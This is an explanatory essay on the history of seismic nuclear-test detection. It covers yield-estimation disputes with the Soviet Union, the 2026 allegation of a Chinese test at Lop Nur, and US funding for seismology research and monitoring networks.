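### What happened to the old stations and films

The old network closed in 1996, when the GSN was already using many of its sites. The USGS list of GSN stations also includes ten in China and several in Russia, countries the old network could not reach.

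The films remain useful because nobody can record the earthquakes and nuclear tests of the 1960s again. Peterson and Hutt based their 2014 guide to the records on an unpublished draft from the 1970s, which they completed because scans were starting to appear online. An online catalogue page, *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network*, lists three batches of scans, containing 26,824, about 1,000 and about 150,000 images. If each image shows a different film, the scans cover about 5 per cent of the collection's 3.7 million films.

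### Who pays in 2026

The GSN now has about 150 stations. The USGS operates roughly two thirds of them, and NSF supports most of the others through the EarthScope Consortium (formerly IRIS). NSF awarded EarthScope $200 million over five years to run a new National Geophysical Facility, under an agreement completed in September 2025 (NSF 2026). This averages $40 million a year, but it covers much more than the GSN, including instruments that measure slow movements of the Earth's surface.

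The USGS share is less secure. For fiscal 2025 the Department of the Interior (2024) requested $7.4 million for the GSN, and Congress provided about $7 million for 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, USGS (2026) proposed to halve this to $3.5 million. Under the proposal, the USGS would keep about 60 per cent of its stations running and spend nothing on upgrades. If it operates about 100 stations, around 40 would stop sending data. Allowing for inflation, $3.5 million is less than the minimum the 1977 panel recommended for the old network.

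Congress has resisted cuts on this scale. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that the administration asked to cut the USGS's natural hazards budget, which includes the GSN, from $200 million to $137 million, the same total Congress had rejected the year before. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill that recommended $186 million. The bill would keep the earthquake programme at $95 million, so the $14 million cut would have to come from other hazards work, such as volcanoes, coasts or the GSN. The Senate had not yet published its figures, and the two chambers would have to agree before any amount became law.

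The organizations asking Congress for this money now often emphasize defence. In June 2025 the board of the Seismological Society of America approved a *Statement on the Importance of Seismic Research and Monitoring for National Defense*. It calls on Congress to support seismic monitoring, partly because the instruments can detect nuclear tests, track battlefield activity and help check whether both sides are keeping a ceasefire. The statement does not mention plate tectonics, and even its examples of natural hazards often involve the armed forces, such as volcanic eruptions that can threaten Navy ships and underwater landslides that can damage cables carrying military communications.

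In April 2026 a coalition of 80 organizations argued more broadly against the proposed USGS budget. According to Eos, the coalition wrote that the cuts would weaken programmes that support public safety, economic decisions and national security.

The roles of the 1960s have partly reversed, because civilian agencies now pay most of the GSN's running costs and the Air Force uses its data to look for nuclear explosions. Seismologists who want Congress to maintain a civilian budget therefore have good reason to mention the military users.

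It is less clear that this argument works. USGS wrote in its *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) that GSN data were needed to assess the effects of earthquakes on American military bases overseas, warn of tsunamis and detect nuclear tests. In the next year's request, the agency again cited nuclear test monitoring, in the same passage that proposed closing about 40 per cent of its stations.

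## What did earthquake science give back to test detection?

Earthquake research produced better ways to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. It also helped show that the US government was overestimating the size of Soviet tests. For most of the 1980s, American officials used those estimates to claim that the Soviet Union was probably breaking a treaty.

In their 1968 paper on plate tectonics, Isacks and colleagues called the task of distinguishing earthquakes from underground explosions "seismology's chief problem of a political nature", and predicted that the new theory would help solve it. Seismologists would locate events more accurately once they knew how wave speeds vary inside the Earth. The worldwide pattern of focal mechanisms would show what kind of earthquake to expect in each region. New stations might also pick up weaker signals if they were placed where strong, cold rock connected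 them to the source. The prediction about location held up best. Focal mechanisms probably helped less, because the first motions of a doubtful event are often too weak to read.

### Location, depth and surface waves

An accurate location can immediately rule out a nuclear test. According to Isacks and colleagues, island arcs and similar structures release more than 90 per cent of the energy of the world's shallow earthquakes and nearly all the energy of deep ones. Much of this activity is under the sea, where a country would struggle to bury a bomb in secret. But an error of 50 km can make an offshore earthquake appear to be on land. Location alone is rarely enough to rule out a test on land, because a country could test a bomb in an earthquake zone and some earthquakes happen far from any plate boundary.

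Depth is more decisive. The deepest hole anyone has drilled goes down about 12 km, so an event at 30 km must be an earthquake. Seismologists can often measure depth from an echo. Part of the P wave starts upward, bounces off the ground above the source and follows the direct wave to distant stations. The delay is roughly

delay = 2 × depth ÷ wave speed

At a wave speed of 6.5 km a second, the echo from a source 30 km deep arrives about 9 seconds after the direct wave. The echo from a bomb 1 km down arrives within half a second of the direct wave and is hard to separate from it. The same is true of a shallow earthquake, so analysts cannot use depth to show that it wasn't a bomb.

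For shallow events on land, seismologists compare surface waves with body waves, as the Berkner panel suggested in 1959. They do this by comparing the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, with the body-wave magnitude, mb. An explosion releases its energy from a small volume of rock almost instantly, which favours rapid vibrations. In an earthquake with equally strong P waves, a larger patch of fault usually slips over a longer time, which puts more energy into slow waves. If an explosion and an earthquake have the same mb, the earthquake will usually have the larger Ms.

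An explosion's surface waves are weak, though, and those from a small one can be too weak to detect above the background noise. Seismologists then compare P waves with S waves at stations within about 2,000 km. An explosion pushes outward and makes relatively weak S waves, whereas slip on a fault shears the rock and makes strong ones.

They can also compare an event with older ones from the same area. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, so its location alone would have aroused suspicion. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. The signals were also weaker in some directions than in others, as one would expect from a fault.

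Mines and quarries add a third kind of event. In the early 1990s some experts feared that industrial blasts would overwhelm any attempt to monitor a complete test ban. Industrial countries were using about 5 million tons of chemical explosive a year, and a few hundred blasts a year exceeded 1 kiloton. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) found that seismologists detected only about a hundredth as many blasts as these quantities implied. Mining companies usually fire many small charges one after another instead of all at once, so the magnitude is typically 1.5 to 2 units lower than for a single well-buried charge of the same total size, and the waves are 30 to 100 times smaller.

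### Why the Nevada formula failed in Kazakhstan

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. Both countries said they were keeping to the treaty from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

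Gregory van der Vink worked for IRIS, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which wanted a complete test ban. Their account of officials' motives is therefore partisan, but it draws heavily on the officials' own testimony.

Stations all over the world could easily detect and identify a 150-kiloton explosion. The argument was about how large each test had been. Most of the explosions of known yield on which the United States could base a formula had been in Nevada, while the main Soviet test site was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Khalturin and colleagues quote a published formula for each site, with the yield Y in kilotons:

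Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Suppose a Soviet test has an mb of 6.1. Then

Nevada formula: log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, so Y is about 490 kilotons

Semipalatinsk formula: log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.20, so Y is about 160 kilotons

The formulas relating magnitude to yield for Nevada and Kazakhstan differ by 0.4 units of magnitude at 150 kilotons, so the same bomb produces P waves about 2.5 times larger in Kazakhstan. If analysts apply the Nevada formula to a Kazakh test close to the legal limit, the test looks like a flagrant violation.

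The reason lies in the upper mantle, the layer of rock beneath the crust. Under Nevada it is unusually hot, and the crust above is stretching. Hot rock absorbs energy from P waves. Kazakhstan has had no recent geological activity of this kind, and the cooler mantle there lets more energy through. Isacks and Oliver had explained the strong signals from Tonga's cold, sinking slab in a similar way.

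Seismologists could see the problem without plate tectonics, though. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. This showed that the formula did not work everywhere, but one explosion in Alaska could not establish the right correction for Kazakhstan.

An even earlier hint came in 1960, when the Soviet delegation at the test-ban talks reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground in Kyrgyzstan, had produced waves like those a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion would produce under the conditions of the Rainier test in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped work out how to muffle a bomb in a cavity, did not accept the report because it gave no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet report understandable, given what seismologists now know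 about the difference between the sites.

### The charge of "likely" violations

The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which ran the US government's own test-detection network, began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit as soon as it took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977 AFTAC's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the difference between the test sites, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested.

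AFTAC's formula was classified, but the published ones show roughly what halving the correction would do. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has an mb of about 6.08. Subtracting the full 0.4 and applying the Nevada formula gives 150 kilotons, while subtracting only 0.2 gives about 265. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test, which is a reasonable aim for an intelligence agency, but it meant that legal tests near the limit would regularly look illegal.

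From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under President Reagan, spoke of "significant evidence". Arms Control Wonk's *Seismology, Schmeizology* (2007) names two seismologists who supported the charge, Ralph Alewine and Thomas Bache, but maintains there was no such evidence. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the data in 1988. With the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above the limit, but all were within the scatter expected if none had exceeded it.

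Officials also played up the remaining uncertainty. The government described its yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the US negotiators, told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured within the legal limit of 150. A government that wanted to cheat with a 200-kiloton test could not control the direction of the error either, and the test might just as easily be overestimated, at 250 kilotons for example, as underestimated.

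This argument works only for random errors, which differ from test to test. A mistake in the site correction shifts every estimate the same way, so averaging more tests does not remove it. The correction therefore mattered a great deal, and some American caution was justified until somebody had measured Soviet explosions of known yield.

Random errors could be reduced with measurements the government already knew how to make. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, combining them gives

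F = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

If each method of estimating yield is uncertain by a factor of 2, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Surface waves were one alternative to P waves for estimating yield. *Seismic magnitudes of underground nuclear explosions*, published in 1973, put the average error of surface-wave yields at about 20 per cent, even for a site where nobody had calibrated the formula.

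Another alternative was the Lg wave, which travels through the crust rather than the mantle, so hot mantle beneath a test site affects it much less. Otto Nuttli of Saint Louis University used Lg waves to estimate the yields of tests at Semipalatinsk. Ringdal and Fyen (1988) report that his data came from the WWSSN. Those data were probably the network's most direct contribution to the dispute.

In another study, Nuttli found that P waves from the second Soviet site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, needed a correction of only 0.2 relative to Nevada. He estimated the largest test there since April 1976 at about 145 kilotons. Yields estimated from surface waves were nearly identical for the seven largest Kazakh tests up to 1982, at close to 150 kilotons. Soviet engineers were evidently designing tests to stay under some limit, most likely the treaty's.

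### The cable and the joint experiment

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty around an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. How quickly the cable shortens shows how fast the shock wave is expanding, and a formula converts that speed into yield.

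The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. CORRTEX, like seismology, infers yield from the movement of rock, although the administration called the method "direct". At a depth of 700 metres, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The OTA concluded that CORRTEX would not be much better than well-calibrated seismic measurements.

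Administration witnesses told a House committee that the OTA report was "flawed" but gave no technical evidence when the committee asked for it. In an unprecedented foreword to the published hearing, the committee's chairman criticized the witnesses for making charges they could not support.

CORRTEX's larger limitation was that it could measure only announced tests, because technicians had to prepare the site in advance. It could not find secret tests, so it would be useless under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post and opposed a ban, wrote in 1988 that officials hoping to slow progress toward one regarded these limitations "as virtues". His statement is better evidence of motive than anything the ban's supporters said, although he did not speak for every official.

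In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. CORRTEX reportedly put the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismographs had put it at 140 kilotons, as planned. American officials said the test was legal, and they were probably right, because the CORRTEX reading exceeded the limit by much less than its margin of error. They had made less allowance for error when judging measurements of Soviet tests.

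The United States could have had calibration data much earlier. The original treaty required the two countries to exchange the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area once they ratified it. Senators hesitated to ratify it partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and without ratification the countries exchanged no yields until June 1988.

In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that watches for nuclear tests, had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, thousands of kilometres away. Van der Vink and Paine plotted these recordings against the published yields, and all four fell within the 30 per cent margin claimed for CORRTEX. The comparison rests on only four tests and on yields reported by the Soviet side. Ringdal (1989) used the Norwegian records and also concluded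 that Lg waves could give very accurate yield estimates where the signal was strong enough.

In 1990 the annual US report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violations. It said instead that "past evidence suggested" that several tests had exceeded the limit.

### The private seismographs in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to install three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. American negotiators had proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1979, and the Soviet side accepted a few months later. But by then the United States had tightened its export controls because of the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment.

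The private stations showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments near its most sensitive test site. Scientists could also use in-country stations to study how well seismic waves travelled through Kazakhstan. The private stations did not directly settle the argument over yields. For their first months there were no nuclear explosions to measure, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987.

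In September 1987 the two countries' scientists recorded three chemical explosions there. Khalturin and colleagues list two of 9 tons each, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, compared with the 2.9 or so that the Semipalatinsk formula gives for that amount of explosive. The third used 20 tons but reached only 2.7 because it blew out at the surface. Even a few tons of well-buried explosive could therefore produce a measurable signal in this rock.

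In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the USGS take over the work and install 12 stations, but the White House rejected the idea. Meanwhile, Barker complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions. The following year the administration told a House committee that stations on Soviet territory would serve "no practical purpose" for checking CORRTEX, and that there were too few data to support seismologists' claims of accuracy. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the administration did not want the data.

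### Experts who could disagree in public

Lynn Sykes moved from studying earthquakes to detecting nuclear tests. In *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, a Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory interview about his book *Silencing the Bomb*, he says his early work had nothing to do with nuclear testing. By 1974 he was on the US team negotiating the 150-kiloton treaty. He recalls that two people controlled virtually all the information on converting seismic measurements into Soviet yields, and that both seemed determined to prevent a complete test ban. He also accuses officials at DARPA (formerly ARPA) of trying to "bottle the subject up". But he could publish his own estimates, and he took part in at least five congressional hearings in the 1980s. Sykes has campaigned against testing for decades, so his recollections give one side of the argument.

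Some of the critics were insiders. AFTAC's panel had accepted the need for a correction, and the OTA worked for Congress. Jack Evernden of the USGS and Gerald Marsh of Argonne National Laboratory explained the difference between the test sites in the August 1987 *Physics Today* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), and said the views were their own. Paul Richards of Lamont spent a year at the government's arms control agency under Reagan. The sharper division was between people who analysed the records and officials who opposed further limits on testing.

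Civilian earthquake research made this kind of disagreement possible. Universities had trained people who understood the data but did not depend on the Pentagon for their whole careers. Because the network's records were on sale, these researchers could test an official claim without a security clearance. Their knowledge of the mantle also gave a physical reason for the correction, which would otherwise have looked like a convenient adjustment in the Soviet Union's favour. The Defense Department had itself funded much of this expertise through Vela Uniform.

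They won the technical argument much sooner than the political one. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the strategy of delay worked, because the two governments spent most of a decade arguing over large tests instead of negotiating a complete ban. Negotiators did not finish the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1996.

### The accusation against China

That treaty has still not entered into force, but its organization, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring system. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated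 the treaty. DiNanno also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons and was setting off explosions in large cavities to hide them. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, added that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The CTBTO (2026) replied that its system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, and published coordinates that are about 60 km from each other. Both events were far below the level of about 500 tons at which the system can identify a nuclear test, so the organization could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

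Independent seismologists gave the claim partial support. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the ratio of the different waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and an earthquake can produce a similar ratio when recorded from only one direction. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

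The size of the supposed explosion is as uncertain as its nature. Dando thought magnitude 2.75 would correspond to a yield of perhaps tens of tons if the bomb had been packed tightly in rock. The Semipalatinsk formula gives only about 5 tons, but seismologists derived it from far larger explosions. The ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 are no better as a guide because they were also much larger, with magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026).

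A cavity adds further uncertainty because it muffles the explosion. The greatest muffling on record, in salt, reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70. Liang cites a National Academies estimate of a factor of 20 to 40 for harder rock such as the granite at Lop Nur. An apparent yield of 5 tons would then mean a bomb of 100 to 200 tons, and one of 20 tons would mean 400 to 800 tons.

In the 1980s dispute, the Soviet tests were large and many stations recorded them clearly, so outside experts had good grounds for saying the government was wrong. For the 2020 event, they can say only that the public evidence is weaker than Yeaw suggested. The government may have better secret evidence, such as intercepted conversations or traces of radioactive material, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it did. A country could ask for an on-site inspection once the treaty is in force, but nine of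 the countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

Experts in this field can also face personal risk. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, July 2026) reported that China had been holding Youlin Chen, an American seismologist, on spying charges since November 2024. Senator Edward Markey called the detention wrongful.

In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials had been quietly talking with China about its growing arsenal, amid doubts over its compliance with the test ban. On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a muffled nuclear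 test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). An experiment with a known amount of explosive can help seismologists calibrate their estimates for muffled tests, but they will still have to correct for the difference between the rock around the tunnel and the rock at Lop Nur.

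## What kept test-detection research funded?

Test-detection research survived mainly because people in Congress, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies wanted to know about nuclear explosions. Its contribution to earth science did little to protect its budget. In 1969 the National Research Council's Committee on Seismology warned that Vela Uniform was changing its emphasis in a way that "markedly decreases support for basic research in seismology", just when a revolution in the understanding of the Earth seemed to be under way. The committee's chairman, Jack Oliver, was well placed to argue for the civilian benefits, having served on the Berkner panel and co-written the 1968 synthesis on plate tectonics. ARPA, one of the committee's sponsors, heard that argument but still cut its seismic research budget from $31 million to $12 million between 1970 and 1973.

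### What ARPA spent

By 1970 the US government had spent $202 million on seismology for test detection. According to the National Research Council's 1997 study, this included large sums for building and running arrays.

An array is a group of seismometers that work together as one instrument. A computer shifts their records in time so that a wave from a distant event lines up on all of them, and then adds the records. With N instruments, the wave becomes N times larger, but random noise grows only by a factor of √N, so

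improvement in signal-to-noise ratio = N ÷ √N = √N

The Large Aperture Seismic Array (LASA) in Montana, which President Johnson dedicated in October 1965, followed a design that allowed for 500 or more seismometers. Adding the records of 500 seismometers would improve the signal-to-noise ratio about 22 times if the noise at each were independent. In practice, neighbouring seismometers pick up some of the same noise, which adding records does not cancel.

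Officials hoped for a great deal from LASA, according to the history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s. Robert Frosch, who ran the Vela programme, reportedly said that $200 million "isn't important if it leads to a breakthrough in the arms race". In late 1965, before anyone had analysed much data from Montana, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made a preliminary decision to fund plans for 10 to 12 such arrays around the world, but he soon reversed it. In 1966 outside reviewers concluded that the array had reduced noise less than its designers had projected, and that a network of smaller, more ordinary stations would work at least as well for much less money. ARPA still added large arrays in Norway and Alaska for research, and running them all burdened its budget for years.

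From 1970 to 1987 the National Research Council gives a figure for each year, covering fundamental research and the development of arrays but not the Air Force's routine monitoring. Prices almost tripled over this period. To convert a budget to 1970 dollars, one can multiply it by the US consumer price index for 1970 and divide by the index for the year in question. For 1979:

$8 million × 38.8 ÷ 72.6 = $4.3 million

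| Year | ARPA seismic research budget ($ million) | In 1970 dollars ($ million) | Test-ban events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | 31.0 | |
| 1971 | 20 | 19.2 | Public dispute over how well seismology can identify tests |
| 1972 | 19 | 17.6 | Senate votes to leave the research with ARPA |
| 1973 | 12 | 10.5 | |
| 1974 | 10 | 7.9 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty signed |
| 1975 | 9 | 6.5 | |
| 1976 | 12 | 8.2 | 150-kiloton limit takes effect |
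| 1977 | 11 | 7.0 | Talks on a complete ban begin |
| 1978 | 9 | 5.4 | Talks continue |
| 1979 | 8 | 4.3 | Talks continue |
| 1980 | 11 | 5.2 | Talks end without a treaty |
| 1981 | 15 | 6.4 | |
| 1982 | 18 | 7.2 | |
| 1983 | 18 | 7.0 | |
| 1984 | 14 | 5.2 | First formal US charge of a "likely" Soviet violation; such charges continue until 1990 |
| 1985 | 14 | 5.0 | Soviet Union stops testing |
| 1986 | 15 | 5.3 | |
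| 1987 | 16 | 5.5 | Soviet Union resumes testing |

The budget fell by 86 per cent in nine years, measured in 1970 dollars. Starting from the first year exaggerates the drop, because that year's $31 million was well above the average for the 1960s and probably included a lot of spending on arrays, but even from 1971 the fall was 78 per cent. The budget then rose by about 70 per cent after inflation, more than doubling in current dollars, but this recovery never brought it back to its 1974 level.

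### Treaties or plate tectonics?

The decline started before 1970. ARPA's requests for its whole test-detection office, which also paid for satellites, fell from $59 million for fiscal 1966 to $39 million for 1970 and $19 million for 1975. Spending shrank throughout the years in which seismologists confirmed transform faults, mapped the sinking slabs and measured the stresses inside them. Some of the fall was unrelated to opinions of the science, because the arrays were finished, the satellites moved to the Air Force, and the Vietnam War put pressure on every Pentagon research budget. Still, if the civilian payoff had been a strong argument for money, one would expect the decline to have at least paused around 1968.

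Treaty events fit the figures only a little better. When the United States joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground tests legal, it committed to keep improving its ability to detect tests. ARPA's historians write that by the end of 1966 a complete ban was no longer a national priority, which fits the budget decline that followed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 came just before the budget's small rise in 1976. Part of that rise may have occurred because the government moved the start of its fiscal year from July to October that year and had to budget for an extra three months.

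The talks of 1977 to 1980 are harder to connect to funding. They were the most serious attempt at a complete ban since the early 1960s, but ARPA's budget reached its lowest point during them. Delay might explain this, since officials begin preparing a budget well over a year before the money is spent. The increases of 1980 to 1982 would then be a late response to the talks. But they could equally be a response to the dispute over Soviet yields, which had begun in private in the late 1970s, or a small part of the general rise in US military spending. Neither explains why the budget fell to $14 million in 1984, when the dispute turned into a formal accusation and military spending was still rising.

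The eighteen annual figures provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each year's budget starts from the last one. In effect, they record three movements: a long fall, a short rise and a partial fall. Many different histories could fit those movements if the delay between an event and its effect on the budget can be set anywhere from zero to three years. The effect of plate tectonics on funding is even harder to test, because the discovery happened once and there are no later budgets without it for comparison.

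Treaties more clearly influenced the choice of research subjects. From the late 1960s ARPA put more effort into studying ways to evade detection, such as muffling a test in a cavity or hiding it in the waves of an earthquake. In the 1990s, when a complete test ban was in prospect, the Air Force's university programme gave high priority to locating and identifying events. It gave only moderate priority to estimating magnitude, which had been central to the yield dispute, presumably because a complete ban prohibits tests of any size.

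### The programme ARPA planned to end

For the early 1970s, ARPA's historians interviewed the officials who made the decisions, which gives better evidence than the budget figures. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, wanted to move much of the underground detection work to the Air Force. The attempts failed, partly because the Air Force did not consider such research one of its normal missions. Foster also knew that a transfer or a deep cut would upset supporters of arms control. He recalled that the Pentagon carried the programme at a higher level "in deference to them, than we otherwise would have". Others in his office saw the programme as a tax that ARPA had to pay every year to keep supporters of a test ban happy.

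By the spring of 1972, ARPA planned to stop funding work on using seismology to check a test ban. Its budget request for fiscal 1973 included just over $7 million for this work and stated that the programme would end in fiscal 1974. A quarrel over a conference summary kept the programme from ending.

In July 1970 ARPA gathered university seismologists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to discuss how to tell explosions from earthquakes. One of ARPA's programme managers, a respected scientist who favoured a test ban, wrote an optimistic summary of the meeting. In April 1971 the *Washington Post* reported that seismologists could now identify even the smallest American and Soviet tests, much more than the summary had claimed. ARPA tried to withdraw the summary and replaced it with a more cautious one. Three seismologists in San Diego who had seen both versions said that the original represented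 their views better, and Senator Clifford Case accused ARPA of suppressing scientific results.

Case then proposed to transfer the seismic programme and its budget of about $10 million to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). ACDA did not want the programme, because it cost as much as the agency's entire budget and officials there doubted that they could protect the money or manage the work. To defeat the proposal, Foster promised in writing that the Defense Department would pursue the research vigorously and pay for it. In May 1972 the Senate rejected the transfer by 45 votes to 33. ARPA's historians think that without this controversy the office would probably have closed by about 1974.

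The historians' list of arguments from this debate does not include plate tectonics. ARPA's defenders talked about management, ACDA's access to the results and ARPA's progress in detecting tests. ARPA's leaders knew about the science. Charles Herzfeld, who directed the agency from 1965 to 1967, believed that Vela had "changed geology completely". University seismologists as a group did not defend ARPA, although many of them had benefited from its money. The historians suggest that the programme did not build up loyal supporters because its purposes were too unclear, its managers changed too often and the subject of a test ban was too emotional.

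The history has its own bias, because ARPA paid for it and its main witnesses were former directors, who naturally remember struggles inside the Pentagon better than the views of geologists. But Foster's promise and the Senate vote are on record, and both concerned nuclear testing.

### When civilian usefulness was a handicap

ARPA did try to get money for earthquake research openly. Around 1970 its test-detection office started a programme called Military Geophysics, which studied what causes earthquakes and whether people could eventually control them. ARPA requested $7 million for it in fiscal 1970. ARPA's director, Eberhardt Rechtin, said nobody else was doing the work and justified it as a way to reduce earthquake damage to military installations worth billions of dollars. The House Appropriations Committee did not think the need was military enough and had the programme removed from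 the fiscal 1973 budget.

Congress had become suspicious of military money for general science. In 1969 it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct connection to a military function. Rechtin later complained that officials would no longer give a university money "unless it was an obvious need to protect a tank". A programme manager who emphasized what Vela had done for geology therefore risked being asked why the Pentagon was paying for it. But university seismologists may have had more secure funding than many other scientists supported by the military, because detecting Soviet bombs was plainly a military function.

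### The Air Force's own mission

Part of the effort never depended on Congress's interest in a treaty. American governments wanted to know what bombs other countries were developing whether or not a ban was under negotiation, so they had a separate reason to keep AFTAC, the Air Force centre with its own classified monitoring network. Continued testing gave AFTAC more to do. In the 1990s it also ran the US national data centre for the test ban.

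ARPA's research gradually moved closer to this work. In the late 1960s ARPA renamed its test-detection office Nuclear Monitoring Research and began spending more on working out the yield and design of foreign bombs. ARPA's historians point out that intelligence agencies had more use for these results than treaty negotiators did.

However, an organization with a monitoring network does not always support new research. The strongest technical criticism of LASA came from experts associated with the existing classified system, which a worldwide set of arrays would have rivalled. Their objections turned out to be largely right. But Jack Ruina, an earlier ARPA director who generally supported a test ban, thought ARPA had let the organization managing its contracts hold back the work and had not given enough people access to the data.

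AFTAC's survival did not guarantee that it would have the experts it needed, either. *Conclusions and Recommendations*, from the National Academies' 1997 study, said that the national data centre needed more staff with doctorates to recognize useful research and put it into practice. A monitoring organization can run for years on established methods, but someone has to develop new ones to detect smaller explosions.

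### University contracts

ARPA gave universities about $6 million a year until 1983, and the Air Force's basic research office added about $0.5 million a year. ARPA's university funding was less than a fifth of its seismic budget in 1970 but about three quarters in 1979, because the budget shrank and most of the cuts fell on arrays and other contracts. If the funding did stay near $6 million, though, inflation cut its value by about 60 per cent between 1970 and 1983.

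The money paid for training as well as results. In *Charles Archambeau*, an interview record from the American Institute of Physics, the seismologist recalls joining one of the largest classes ever to enter geophysics at Caltech, in 1959. Most of his fellow students agreed that they could not have afforded such an education without Vela. They worked as research associates on Defense Department contracts throughout their graduate studies. Cutting such contracts could therefore reduce the number of experts ten years later, even if it did not affect monitoring at the time.

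After 1983 an Air Force laboratory managed ARPA's fundamental research, and a growing share of ARPA's budget went to regional arrays and a computer centre called the Center for Seismic Studies. The centre later became the prototype for the data centre of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Companies did much of this work, which was useful for monitoring, but writing operational software offered little to professors supervising graduate students.

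Congress stepped in again in 1990, taking money from ARPA and setting up a separate university programme under the Air Force's basic research office. The programme ran from 1991 to 1996 and provided about $3.3 million a year in grants and contracts in its last four years. Allowing for inflation, that was roughly a third of what ARPA alone had given universities in 1983. Other scientists reviewed each proposal for quality, and AFTAC and ARPA judged its relevance. The office issued 57 awards, for work such as mapping how Lg waves travel through the crust of Eurasia and Africa. But the programme faced budget trouble every year, and the National Research Council found that many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

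In fiscal 1995 the Air Force laboratory had another $11.3 million for outside research from seven sources, including $3.7 million from the Energy Department, $2.7 million from AFTAC and $2.4 million from ARPA. Together with the university programme, these three contributions provided about $12 million a year for universities and some companies. With so many contributors, a researcher could lose a grant because of a decision by officials who did not know about the project.

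### The year after the treaty

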